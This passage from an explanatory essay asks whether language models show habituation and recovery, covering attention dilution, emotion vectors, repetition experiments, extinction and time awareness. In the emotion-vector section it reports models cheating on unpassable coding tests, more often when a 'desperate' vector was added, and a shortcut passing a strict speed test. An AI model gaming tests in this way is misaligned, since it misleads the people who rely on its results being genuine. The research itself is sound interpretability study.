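A transformer in a silent session therefore matches the last column of the table. Its response may fall with repetition, but waiting can't bring it back. If withholding the stimulus means giving the model no input at all, no decline within a session meets the second condition for habituation, which is recovery.

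### Could tokens count as time?

One reply is that a transformer's nearest equivalent to a rest might be a stretch of neutral text rather than silence. A resting animal still breathes and hears things, and its body chemistry keeps running, but a transformer computes only when it processes tokens. On this view, a researcher should follow the forty presentations with a few thousand words about something else and then test again.

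Neutral text is still input, so it can change the response even if no trace of the stimulus has faded. Suppose one earlier token has an attention score of 2 and every other token has a score of 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.4 and exp(0) is 1, the earlier token gets a weight of 7.4/17.4, or 0.42, if there are ten others. With a hundred others it gets 7.4/107.4, or 0.07. Its key and value are unchanged, but the total weight is shared among more tokens. (A trained model may avoid this dilution by giving irrelevant text very low scores.) Any return of the response after neutral text would therefore be closer to the effect of the ozone pulse than to that of a rest, and should be called elicited recovery.

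Smart and colleagues also place transformers outside the family of systems with fading memory. They argue that nothing in the design makes earlier text lose influence with distance, because attention retrieves material by its content. They note that memory limits can still cause a kind of forgetting, since software may discard old tokens or restrict attention to a sliding window of recent ones. A response could then return once the repetitions are dropped. But only new tokens push them out, so a pause without new text would still have no effect.

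### Models whose state fades with each token

Recurrent models work differently. They compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size and update it with each token. In the simplest case the update is

new state = a × old state + b × input,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is one half, this is the memory from the worked example with tokens in place of time slots. Four neutral tokens after the last pulse would bring the response back to 0.94.

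State-space models are a modern family of this type. S4, an early version, used linear layers whose decay rate did not depend on the input. Mamba, a later version, made the rate depend on the current token, which makes recovery harder to predict because one neutral token might erase most of the trace and another might leave it intact.

Smart and colleagues see a similarity between these models and their leaky memory, since recent input affects how much the system retains, but they do not regard the models as habituation circuits. A fading state allows recovery, but whether repeated input weakens a response depends on what the model learned in training. Some newer models also alternate recurrent layers with attention layers, so the recurrent layers lose earlier input while the attention layers keep a full record of it. An experimenter who finds recovery after neutral text therefore needs to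 know which type of model produced it.

None of these designs makes an overnight wait matter, because the state changes when a token arrives and at no other time.

### Does anything inside the model act like a carried state?

A transformer could still recompute something like a level of hunger or frustration at each token from the preceding text. If that level rose with each setback and stayed high through unrelated passages, it would act much like a state carried forward within the session.

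In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of persistence in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion, and averaged the model's activations (the numbers it calculates internally) over those stories. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. This left one direction for each emotion, an "emotion vector", and they could measure how strongly the model's activations pointed in that direction at any token.

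The vectors affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues added or subtracted the "desperate" vector while the model worked on coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5 per cent of the time with the strongest subtraction and about 70 per cent of the time with the strongest addition. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect.

But the vectors mostly follow the current passage. Sofroniew and colleagues describe them as "locally scoped", meaning that they reflect the emotion relevant to the upcoming words, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. In one test, a user wrote that things had been either "really hard" or "really good" in a marriage, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the two versions differed on the "happy" vector. The difference became small during the description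 of the party and large again just before the model's reply, which depended on the state of the marriage. A persistent mood would probably not fade and return like this, so the pattern looks more like the model retrieving information when it is relevant.

Sofroniew and colleagues also searched directly for a lasting emotional state. They wrote dialogues in which a speaker had a stated emotion but hid it or talked about something else, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activations. The classifier chose among 15 emotions, so guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time. It was right 76 per cent of the time when the speaker hid the emotion and 39 per cent when the speaker discussed a neutral topic. But it responded weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages it responded to most strongly had little emotional content. They suspect it had learned quirks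 of the training dialogues.

They do not rule out a lasting state, which might exist in a form that their methods miss or be implicit in the cached keys and values, where attention can retrieve it when needed. They also question whether persistence is the right thing to look for, since a transformer can recall earlier text at any moment and has less need than a brain to keep a state active. This matters for habituation and satiation because a level that the model recalculates from the text can rise or fall only as the text grows, so it cannot wear off during a pause.

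### Representations that strengthen over repeated failure

The closest thing to a build-up appears when a model keeps failing. Sofroniew and colleagues tracked the activation of the "desperate" vector during one run of a task with an unrealistically strict speed test. The activation started low, rose when the tests failed, and stayed high as further attempts failed. It dropped when a shortcut passed the tests, partly recovered while the model checked the result, and dropped again at the end.

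Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety and behaviour, describes a much longer run of failures. Claude was trying to answer a simple question, but the tool it needed returned nothing on 847 consecutive attempts. The "frustrated" vector peaked during the first dozen or so attempts. The "desperate" vector rose gradually and then fluctuated, and the "sorry" vector rose towards the end as the model repeatedly drafted an apology.

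Both of these are single transcripts. The same system card also reports averages over 40 cases of "answer thrashing", a rare fault in which the model tries to write one word, writes another, notices, and repeats the mistake. Activation of the vectors for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped at the first error, stayed high while the errors continued, and returned to baseline when the model recovered. The vectors for "safe", "content" and "calm" showed the opposite pattern.

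These patterns resemble a drive in that something grows while the model fails to get a result and falls when it gets one. Adding the "desperate" vector also makes the model more willing to cheat, much as hunger makes a rat press a lever harder.

A simpler explanation is that the vectors reflect the text. By the 800th attempt, the context contained hundreds of failed commands, and the model had written comments in its code such as "This is getting desperate". A vector that responds to desperate passages would be strongly active there even if nothing had accumulated. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could give the model a short context stating that 800 attempts have failed and compare the vector's strength with its strength in the full transcript.

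*World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives a reason to take the simpler explanation seriously. It repeats part of the emotion study with static word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors were enough to identify the emotion in a story, even when the writer had to avoid naming it, because such stories still contain many words that tend to occur near the emotion word. The replication used new stories, since the originals are not public. It concerns only whether emotions can be read from the activations, so it does not challenge the evidence that adding a vector changes behaviour.

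Word associations cannot explain everything that the emotion vectors track. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude two versions of a message from someone who felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. The dose was 1,000 milligrams in one version and a dangerous 8,000 in the other. Although the messages differed by only one digit, the "terrified" vector was clearly higher for the larger dose in the later layers. The vectors can therefore reflect what a situation means, and might reflect that 800 failures are worse than eight. They would still be reflecting the situation described in the text, computed again at every token.

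Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports what looks like fatigue. During a very long code optimisation session, a decoder that translates a model's activations into short English descriptions produced phrases such as "I'm tired, risk of errors increases" at the points where the model decided to wind down. The model's own text never mentioned tiredness. Anthropic warns that the decoder can invent things, and that its output shows at most what the model associates with its situation. Another case in the card suggests that such descriptions need not follow the amount of work done. A model stopped an exhaustive search after using a tool once, and the decoder described the token budget as used up when 2.43 million tokens remained.

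*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude's emotion representations change its output but do not reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that the representations affect behaviour but argues that a lasting emotional character would need continuity over time, so that one episode adds to the next.

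Zare also cites an animal experiment that shows what evidence of a carried state looks like. Vinograd and colleagues (2024) stimulated cells in the hypothalamus. Activity pushed in one direction accumulated and persisted after the stimulation ended, while activity pushed in other directions soon fell back. A similar test on a language model would add the "desperate" vector over a few hundred tokens of a text fixed in advance, stop, and measure the vector over the neutral text that follows. The text would be the same with and without the added vector, so any lasting difference would have to come through the cached keys and values.

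## What happens when the same input is repeated within one context?

Repeating text usually makes a language model more likely to produce it again, which is the opposite of habituation. According to *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), the probability of a sentence rises almost steadily as copies are added to the context. Ten copies raised it significantly in every model tested, including OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Even for strings of random tokens, the probability rose from close to zero to close to one.

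In a more recent experiment, the measured probability rose over the first few copies and then fell. The fall shows up only at some positions in the text.

### Why repetition usually raises a probability

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations, called attention heads, in parallel. Some of them, called induction heads, continue patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the context and A appears again, an induction head retrieves B and raises its probability. This happens even if the tokens are meaningless. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has read "Category 40 ids node struction". When it later reads "Category 40 ids node", it predicts "struction".

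Niu and colleagues found a simpler effect that needs no pattern. They compared the probability of each answer to a factual question with and without a short context before it. Any token in the context became more likely as an answer, even a single random word. For example, putting "Promotion" before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh makes "Promotion" a more probable answer. Such tokens usually start with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and the context could multiply it by 10 to 100. This effect, which they call contextual entrainment, occurred in GPT-2 XL and all four Llama models they tried.

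A small share of the attention heads produces most of the effect. When Llama-3.1-8B read that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then had to name the capital of Nigeria, Berlin and Moscow were its second and fourth most likely answers. After Niu and colleagues switched off 36 of the model's 1,024 heads, those answers fell to 53rd and 68th.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) reports the same effect for whole sentences across 26 models from seven families. After reading "Paris is part of France", a model gives that sentence a higher probability as an answer to "Which country is Tokyo in?" The context also changed what the models wrote. Llama-3.1-8B answered 79.4 per cent of factual questions correctly with no context, but 22.4 per cent after a false statement about the subject of the question. Switching off between 2 and 4 per cent of the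 attention heads roughly halved the entrainment.

These experiments on entrainment present a word or sentence once, so they measure priming, a rise in the probability of something because it appeared recently. They set the baseline for repetition, because any response that weakens over forty repetitions does so despite a general tendency to copy.

The strength of that tendency depends on the model and the text. Liu and Chu found that sentence-level entrainment usually weakens as models grow. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that the direction of this change depends on whether the context is meaningful. They compared Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, using the score a model gives a token before softmax turns scores into probabilities. A false statement raised the score of the wrong answer by 9.69 in the smallest model and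 by 2.30 in the largest. A random word raised its own score by 0.82 in the smallest and 1.97 in the largest. If the repeated stimulus is a meaningless word, a larger model may therefore have a stronger tendency to copy it.

### A word that becomes less likely one sentence later

In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) gave 13 openly available models prompts that began with 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 30 copies of a noun. Wang measured the probability that the same noun would come next, either directly after the copies or at the end of a new sentence such as "The word I keep thinking about is". Each model received between 182 and 258 different nouns.

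Directly after the copies, which Wang tested in only three of the models, the probability climbed and levelled off by about 20 copies, as expected from priming. In the fresh sentence, the probability rose and then fell. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it averaged close to zero with no copies, 0.121 after three, 0.125 after five and 0.062 after thirty. For Qwen2.5-14B, it fell from 0.223 after three copies to 0.065 after thirty.

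To compare models, Wang calculated a drop for each noun,

drop = (P_peak − P₃₀) / P_peak,

where P_peak is the noun's highest probability at any number of copies from 1 to 30, and P₃₀ is its probability after 30. The mean drop ranged from 0.138 in SmolLM2-1.7B to 0.733 in Qwen2.5-14B. In other words, the average noun in Qwen2.5-14B lost nearly three quarters of its peak probability. Every model had a mean drop clearly above zero, and Wang concludes that the fall occurs in all 13.

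That conclusion is a little too strong. The peak is chosen from values that include P₃₀, so the drop can never be negative. A noun scores zero if its probability keeps rising and above zero if its probability merely fluctuates. The average curves are a stricter test. With the sentence quoted above, they turned down before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models, while SmolLM2-1.7B's was still at its highest at 30. The wording also matters, since the average curve for Qwen2.5-7B turned down with only one of the five sentences Wang used.

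The fall is still common. Across all models, sentences and nouns, 55 per cent of the individual curves peaked at ten copies or fewer and then fell more than 30 per cent from that peak. Wang also ran the experiment in Spanish, Chinese, German and French with four multilingual models, and the average curve turned down in 30 of 42 combinations of model, language and sentence.

### What the control conditions rule out

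In four models, Wang replaced the 30 copies with other material and measured the noun's probability at the end of the same fresh sentence. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The last column is the summed probability of words related in meaning to the noun.

| Text before the fresh sentence | Probability of the noun | Combined probability of related words |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of the noun | 0.062 | 0.003 |
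| 3 copies of the noun | 0.121 | 0.005 |
| Nothing | Below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 30 random nouns | Below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 30 words related to the noun | 0.012 | 0.154 |
| 30 copies of "table" | Below 0.001 | 0.001 |

Wang concludes that exact repetition of the noun causes its probability to rise and then fall, and that prompt length, repetition in general and exposure to related words do not. The table supports this for the rise. It is weaker evidence about the fall, because the noun does not appear in the last four conditions, so its probability never rises to a level it could fall from. A better control would keep three copies of the noun and add 27 other words. If the probability fell just as far, length or distance would be enough to explain the fall.

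A small pilot experiment comes closer to this. Wang stated the noun once as an answer, added a block of up to 30 words and then asked for the answer again. When the block consisted of random nouns or copies of "table", the noun's probability did not rise and then fall. When it consisted of copies of the noun itself, the probability dropped slightly in three of the four models, by between 0.058 and 0.136, and practically not at all in OLMo-2-7B. This suggests that length alone does not cause the effect, though the effect was much weaker in the pilot than in the main experiment.

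Wang also measured the last layer's attention to the copies when the model predicted the final word. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, attention per copy fell by about 70 per cent between 3 and 30 copies, but the share of attention going to all the copies together rose from 11 to 47 per cent. This share also rose in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B. In ModernBERT-large, which fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it, the share rose only from 9 to 14 per cent. These measurements cover only ten nouns. They show how attention changes alongside the noun's probability, but Wang did not alter the attention to test whether that would change the probability.

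The design draws partly on research on semantic satiation, in which a word seems to lose its meaning after a person repeats it many times. Wang calls some of the curves "satiation-like" only to describe their shape, and does not claim that anything like human fatigue produces them. They are also not satiation in the sense used for animals, since the models did nothing to obtain the nouns.

### Repeating a claim a thousand times

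In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models give in to a claim they at first resist if it is repeated often enough, as a person might. They gave six models a question, then up to 1,000 copies of a statement asserting a particular answer, and then a cue to answer. Some answers changed almost at once, some changed only after many copies, and others never changed.

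Hu and colleagues prove that the model's prediction must settle down as the number of copies grows. A simplified version of the argument uses the attention weights. Suppose that each copy gets a weight of 1 before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and that the rest of the prompt gets 10 in total. With N copies, the share of attention that goes to the claim is

N / (N + 10).

The share is 0.09 for one copy, 0.50 for ten, 0.91 for a hundred and 0.99 for a thousand. The first ten copies raise it far more than the last nine hundred, which add only 0.08. In a real model, the weight of a copy also depends on its distance from the answer, but this effect oscillates within bounds and averages out over many copies. The proof extends the result through the layers, assuming an unlimited context window and a common method of encoding position.

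The prediction therefore approaches a limit that depends on the question and the model. If the claimed answer is still less likely than the original one at that limit, no amount of repetition will make the model switch. At 1,000 copies, an estimate of the limit correctly indicated whether the model's preference had changed in 80 to 86 per cent of cases, averaged over the six models. Hu and colleagues calculated the estimate from the model's internal state, also at 1,000 copies, so the result tests the theory but does not show that a short prompt is enough to forecast the change.

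The proof is consistent with Wang's curves, because it shows only that the probability must settle, and a probability can rise and fall before it does. Levelling-off is therefore weak evidence of habituation, since it would occur whether repetition had strengthened or weakened the response.

### When repetition makes a model fail

A language model asked to repeat a single word indefinitely may eventually stop and write about something unrelated. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this to an error in how the model identifies the start of the text, though it can look like boredom or exhaustion.

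Many transformers direct an unusually large share of attention to the first token of a text, a pattern called an attention sink. Yona and colleagues found that it forms in two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token as different from the rest. One or two neurons in an early layer then respond to the mark and make the token's vector extremely large, which attracts attention in later layers.

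A long run of identical tokens makes the first step fail. In Llama-2, the layer identifies the first token by its having no other tokens to attend to. A token that follows hundreds of copies of itself also has almost nothing different to attend to, so the layer marks it as a first token too. The same neurons then enlarge its vector, and the text has many attention sinks instead of one. When Yona and colleagues switched those neurons off, the enlargement largely disappeared for both the true first token and the repeated ones.

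Creating a false sink took 450 repetitions in Llama-1-7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in a Mistral model and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. Some words, such as "dust", did not create one in Llama-2. A response that collapses after a thousand repetitions may therefore reflect a fault in how the model identifies the start of a text. Experimenters can reduce this risk by using far fewer repetitions or by repeating a varied task instead of a single token.

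### Which hallmarks of habituation have researchers measured?

Four of the ten hallmarks of habituation concern what happens during the repetition and can be compared directly with these results. They are the weakening of the response, its specificity to the repeated stimulus, and the effects of how often and how intensely the stimulus is presented.

The response weakened in Wang's experiment, but most of the average curves rise before they fall, so they do not meet Smart and colleagues' requirement that no response be larger than the one before it. McSweeney found that animals working for food also speed up before they slow down, so an initial rise does not necessarily rule out habituation in a broader sense. A more basic difference from the animal experiments is that Wang measured how likely a model was to produce the stimulus itself, whereas a fly's jump is a separate event from the darkness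 that triggers it. Presenting the same question or remark many times and measuring a separate reaction, such as the length of the reply, would be closer to the animal experiments.

The evidence on specificity is incomplete. A full test would weaken the response to one noun and then check whether the response to a second noun is still strong. Wang did not do this. In the pilot, repeating "table" did not make another noun's probability rise and fall as repeating that noun did. But words related to the repeated noun also became less likely as it was repeated. In ModernBERT-large, their combined probability fell from 0.027 after three copies to 0.015 after thirty, while the noun's own probability fell proportionally less, from 0.294 to 0.260. The comparison is rough because the two measures use somewhat different sets of nouns, but it gives no sign that the weakening is confined to the repeated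 word.

Wang did not vary the rate of repetition. For a transformer, the nearest equivalent is the number of other tokens between copies, and Wang always placed the copies back to back. An exploratory test on Qwen3-4B varied this spacing. In one layer, activations for "dog" shrank by 43 per cent over twenty identical sentences, but by only 3 per cent when unrelated sentences separated them. The test covered one word and one model, did not measure the model's output, and comes from a post that the forum rejected.

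None of these experiments varied intensity, which has no obvious meaning for text. A louder noise has more energy, but a word in capital letters is a different token or set of tokens. One possible substitute is how surprising a word is. If rare nouns count as stronger stimuli, the response to them should fade more slowly. Wang found the opposite, a slightly larger drop for rare nouns, but word frequency alone explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation in the drops.

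### What could cause the decline?

Wang's results don't show why the noun becomes less likely. One explanation is that the model predicts a change of subject, because it has learned to continue documents as people usually do. After thirty copies of a word, the most likely next token may be another copy, but a writer who has started a new sentence may be about to introduce something else. This would explain why the probability falls in the new sentence and not directly after the copies.

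Wang tested a version of this idea using some sentences that called for the repeated noun, such as "The word repeated above is", and others that called for a different one, such as "Changing the subject, the new word is". If the model were merely following the sentence's cue, the drop should be larger when the sentence calls for a new word. It was larger in ModernBERT-large (0.312 against 0.129) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.298 against 0.213), but the other two models showed the reverse. In OLMo-2-7B, the drop was 0.661 when the sentence called for the repeated noun and 0.284 when it called for a new one. An expectation of novelty therefore can't be the whole explanation. But Wang did not first check that the sentences calling for a new word made one more likely, so the test may be weaker than it looks.

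Spreading attention over more copies, so that each contributes less, does not explain the effect on its own. If thirty copies all have the same value v, they contribute their total weight times v, however that weight is divided among them. In three of the four models the total weight increased, so the heads should have retrieved more of the noun. The explanation could still hold if the values change as copies accumulate. For example, later copies might carry less information about the noun itself and more about the text being a list of repeated words. False attention sinks are a less likely cause, since they took at least 450 repetitions to form in the models that Yona and colleagues studied, and Wang stopped at 30.

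The model may also have learned a convention against repeating words. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes how one such convention develops, using versions of the Pythia models saved at different points in training. The models were given sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. After 2,000 training steps, the model with 160 million parameters preferred the right name in only 32 per cent of cases, because some of its attention heads copied the repeated name. Later in training, it preferred the right name almost every time.

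The improvement came partly from a head that lowers the score of the repeated name. At the low point, this head gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to the second "John". When Dahiya and Blondin put the head's final weights into the early version of the model, the preference for the right name recovered by 35 to 68 per cent of the improvement that full training produced, depending on model size. The models first learned to copy, and later learned to suppress copying in a context where the repeated word is a poor continuation in English.

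This shows that training can produce suppression of a repeated word, but not that the same thing happens in Wang's experiment. The name in the sentence about Mary and John appears only twice, while Wang's nouns usually became more likely over the first few copies. When Wang compared two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the instruction-tuned version had the larger drop (0.549 against 0.461), which hints that training contributes to the decline. Running Wang's prompts on checkpoints saved during Pythia's training would be a more direct test. If the decline is a learned convention, it should appear later in training than the rise.

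The explanations also overlap. A model that predicts a new word in a new sentence learned to do so from text, and it may make that prediction using attention heads that suppress repeated words.

None of them involves wanting anything. The models did not work for the nouns, could not refuse them and never had to go without them, so they had no need that thirty copies could satisfy. The initial rise is no better evidence of a want. If "Promotion" becomes a more likely answer to a question about mangoes because it appeared just before the question, that does not mean the model has come to like the word.

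## Does a weakened response recover within the same context?

In the noun experiment, most of the nouns were less likely after thirty copies than after three. To tell whether such a decline resembles habituation, a researcher has to test the response again after the copies stop. In an animal experiment, the researcher withholds the stimulus, waits and tests again. With a language model, the interval could be clock time, a message about the time, or other text.

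### What can happen during an interval

If the context stays the same, the passage of clock time doesn't change a transformer's response probabilities. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe a model waiting for input as on standby.

The user or the software can also add a timestamp, such as "It is now 9 a.m. the next day". This changes the model's input, so the model may respond differently. How it responds depends on what it learned in training, which could include how people tend to behave after a night's sleep.

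Other text between the last repetition and the test may change the subject, move the repetitions further back, or take some of the attention they were getting. In a very long session, it may also cause the software to drop or summarise the repetitions.

A researcher can also supply the time without using text. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) fed the elapsed seconds directly into the internal activations of a small Qwen model and trained some added weights to use them. The prompt might describe a stored result and how long it remained valid, and the model had to choose the right action for the time that had passed. It chose correctly in 93 per cent of cases. Accuracy fell to 55 per cent without the time signal and to 33 per cent when the researchers shuffled the times between examples. With shuffled times, the model mostly chose the action that suited the wrong time,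 so it was using the number it received and had no clock of its own. Giving the time as ordinary text, also with extra training, raised accuracy to 99 per cent.

### Extinction, and why it might reverse

The most direct test of recovery in attention-based models concerns extinction, which is related to habituation. If a tone regularly comes before food, a dog begins to salivate at the tone. If the tone then sounds repeatedly without food, this learned response fades because the expected food no longer follows. In habituation, the animal responds without training, and the response fades even though the stimulus never predicted anything.

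Extinguished responses also show spontaneous recovery. *ConFER* (2024), a computational model of fear, offers one explanation, in which extinction leaves the original fear memory in place and adds a competing memory linked to the place where extinction happened. That link weakens over time, so the fear gradually returns, almost completely after 21 simulated days. This kind of recovery requires two memories, and the one that suppresses the response must lose its influence sooner than the other.

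Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, examined whether attention can produce the same effect. The theory covers linear attention, which stores associations in a table of fixed size, S, instead of keeping a separate entry for every token. Qiao treats a token's key, k, as the cue (the tone) and its value, v, as the outcome (the food). Several rules for updating the table then match theories of animal learning. Three of them are:

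- **Accumulation:** new S = S + kᵀv
- **Accumulation with decay:** new S = γS + kᵀv, where γ is between 0 and 1
- **Error correction:** new S = S + βkᵀ(v − kS), where kS is the outcome that the table currently predicts and β sets the speed of learning

A model called DeltaNet uses the error-correcting rule.

During extinction the cue arrives with no outcome, so v is zero. Simple accumulation adds nothing to the table, so the response stays as strong as before. With decay, the whole table shrinks at every step, so the response weakens whichever cue arrives. With error correction, the response to that cue falls towards zero. If β is 0.5 and the key has length 1, a response of 1 falls to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over three trials.

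Suppose the model next reads a series of unrelated items. An update affects the response to the tone only as far as the new item's key overlaps with the tone's key. With no overlap, error correction leaves the response at 0.125 however many items follow. Accumulation also leaves it unchanged, and decay reduces it further, so the response can't recover under any of the three rules. Qiao proves this for a single table, provided that later keys do not overlap with the cue's key and the response is not negative when extinction ends.

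### Testing for recovery in trained models

Real models have several layers and overlapping keys, so the proof does not show how they behave. Qiao therefore trained small models to remember pairs of cues and outcomes, put them through extinction, and tested the cue again after varying numbers of other items. The models had not encountered extinction in training.

Across 60 models in 20 settings, the largest average rise in any setting from one interval to the next was 0.29 per cent of the originally learned response. The largest rise in any single model was 1.62 per cent, but that model's response to a cue it had never seen also rose, by 1.19 per cent.

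Two-layer DeltaNet models had at first seemed to recover 8.11 per cent of the response. This apparent recovery disappeared when Qiao added two controls.

The first was to test a cue the models had never seen. The context contained a single outcome, and the models had some tendency to produce it whatever the cue. If that tendency grows during the interval, the response to the extinguished cue grows too, even though the association between the cue and the outcome has not returned.

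The second was to keep every test within the range of positions used in training. These models have a separate set of numbers for each position in the sequence. Beyond that range, the numbers still have their arbitrary starting values, so a model may respond differently just because the test comes late.

The first control can mislead a researcher who looks only at the difference between the two cues. In one setting, the gap between the extinguished cue and the new one widened by 26.5 per cent of the learned response. Qiao attributes this to a drop in the response to the new cue. For example, if the response to the new cue fell from 8 to 2 and the response to the extinguished cue fell from 10 to 9, the gap would widen from 2 to 7 although neither response had risen.

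Some of the 60 models could not have shown recovery because they had not lost the response. In one-layer models, extinction removed none of the response under accumulation and 1 per cent with decay. It removed 96 per cent in DeltaNet and 99 per cent in models with softmax attention, so these are the models that can test recovery. A separate calculation suggests that error correction erases the association instead of hiding it. After extinction, pairing the cue with its outcome once more restored only 1.06 times the response that one pairing produced for a new cue. If the old association had survived, the restored response should have been larger.

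Qiao's models had at most two layers and learned synthetic pairs, not language. The proof does not cover most large language models, because they use softmax attention, which does not correspond exactly to any of the learning theories. A large model might also keep competing traces in different layers and learn when to rely on each. Qiao's results are good evidence against recovery in small error-correcting models, but much weaker evidence about a commercial chatbot.

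### How filler text can imitate recovery

Softmax attention keeps an entry for every earlier item, so filler text can change a response without removing any trace of the repetitions. Suppose the context contains only ten copies of a remark, and the model gives every item equal weight. The copies get all of the attention at first, but after 30 other items are added, they get 10/40, or 25 per cent.

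To see what this could do to a response, suppose that attention to the copies suppresses it according to

response = 1 − 0.8 × s,

where s is the share of attention that goes to the copies.

| Other items after the ten copies | Attention to the copies | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 30 | 25% | 0.80 |
| 90 | 10% | 0.92 |

The response climbs quickly and then levels off, much like the leaky memory's recovery during silence, but the cause is dilution rather than forgetting. All ten copies are still in the context, with the same keys and values as before. They have less influence only because more items now share the attention.

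An experimenter could check for dilution by putting the 30 other items before the ten copies. With equal weights, the copies would again get 25 per cent of the attention and the response would be 0.80, even though no interval followed the repetitions. A leaky memory would instead give a weak response, because the repetitions would be recent. The experimenter could also follow the filler with a sentence that refers back to the copies. If the response drops again, the model can still use the earlier repetitions.

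Real models do not weight all items equally. In Qiao's untrained calculation with softmax attention, the cue appeared equally often with and without its outcome. Every appearance had the same key and so got the same weight, which halved the response. The response fell by 99 per cent in the trained softmax models, so they had learned to do something other than take a plain average. How much filler dilutes a response therefore has to be measured in each model.

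### Do models register that time has passed?

A timestamp may not restore a weakened response, because models often fail to act on how much time has passed, even though they can usually work it out when someone asks.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested 18 models on a set of conversations called TicToc. Each conversation ends with a question asked after some time has passed, and the model can either answer from an earlier result or use a tool to check again. The delay matters more for a share price, which may be out of date within seconds, than for a published regulation, which rarely changes. People judged which action was better, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on their measure of agreement with these preferences. The best model scored just above 55 per cent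 without timestamps, and none scored above 65 per cent with a timestamp on every message. Most models checked more often when they had timestamps, including in cases where people thought it unnecessary.

The models in that study are now more than a year old, and some of the failure was due to their training. Fine-tuning on similar examples greatly improved the small open models the researchers tried it on.

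The models also used tools more in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the number of turns as a sign of how old the information is. This complicates using filler in a recovery experiment. If a response returns after twenty turns about something else, the model may be responding as though a lot of time had passed.

Wang and colleagues propose a similar link between text and time, which they call the Token-Time Hypothesis. They showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply in each pair had taken longer to generate. Given only the text, the models chose the longer reply between 67 and 92 per cent of the time. The researchers then added token counts, along with timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time. The two smallest models followed the timestamps in only 16 and 13 per cent of cases,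 while two models trained for reasoning did so in 94 and 99 per cent. The experiment shows that models associate length with duration, but the researchers asked about written records of other conversations and did not test whether a model notices a pause in its own.

Models are also poor at judging how long their own work takes. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) tested models from four families on 68 tasks, and they overestimated the duration by a factor of four to seven. They tended to predict minutes, as a person might need, for tasks that took them seconds. Their estimates after finishing could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

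More recent models are good at calculating elapsed time. In *Before You Continue* (2026), which tests whether assistants notice time-related safety problems, 13 models answered 92.4 per cent of direct questions about elapsed time correctly. Yet in one set of scenarios, models still missed the safety problem in 62 per cent of the cases where they had calculated the time correctly.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, found the same gap between knowing and acting when a user returns to an old conversation. In one example, the user has booked a medical check-up for 6 May and comes back on 5 June to ask how to spend the evening. The saved notes include instructions to fast and rest before the appointment. Su and colleagues kept the conversation and question the same and changed only the date on a virtual clock that the model could consult. They collected 940 responses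 from five models under several conditions.

Four of the models usually checked the clock if the question did not include the date. When they checked it after the appointment date, 42 of their 92 replies still treated the appointment as upcoming. The fifth model never checked the clock after that date, and 25 of its 26 replies made the same mistake. This is expected, because without a clock reading its input was the same whether the appointment was tomorrow or a month ago.

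In 116 of 346 cases, a model's visible reasoning stated that the appointment date had passed, but its reply still told the user to prepare. The error disappeared when the researchers stated outright that the date had passed. Error rates varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the error in 20 of 24 replies after checking the clock, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 21.

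A longer gap did not make the models more likely to update their advice. When Su and colleagues put the clock reading into the conversation themselves, the error occurred in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120 days. Animals usually recover more of a habituated response after a longer rest. The study did not measure a weakened response, but its results suggest that a timestamp showing a longer gap does not necessarily have a larger effect.

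### Why a timestamp elicits recovery

Suppose a model's replies to a repeated remark shrink to a few words, then return to full length after the message "It is now the next morning". This is elicited recovery, because a new input caused it. The response probabilities would have been the same if the experimenter had sent that message one second after the last repetition. If the experimenter had waited all night and then repeated the remark without that message, the reply would have stayed short. The mealworm pupae, by contrast, recovered after an hour in the dark without any signal that time had passed.

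The message plays the same role as the ozone pulse that restored nickel oxide's response. Smart and colleagues describe similar behaviour in related materials whose response weakens under repeated ultraviolet light. To restore the response during the experiment, researchers have to change the material's surroundings or apply a counter-stimulus, because stopping the light is not enough. One research group calls this kind of return "pseudo spontaneous recovery".

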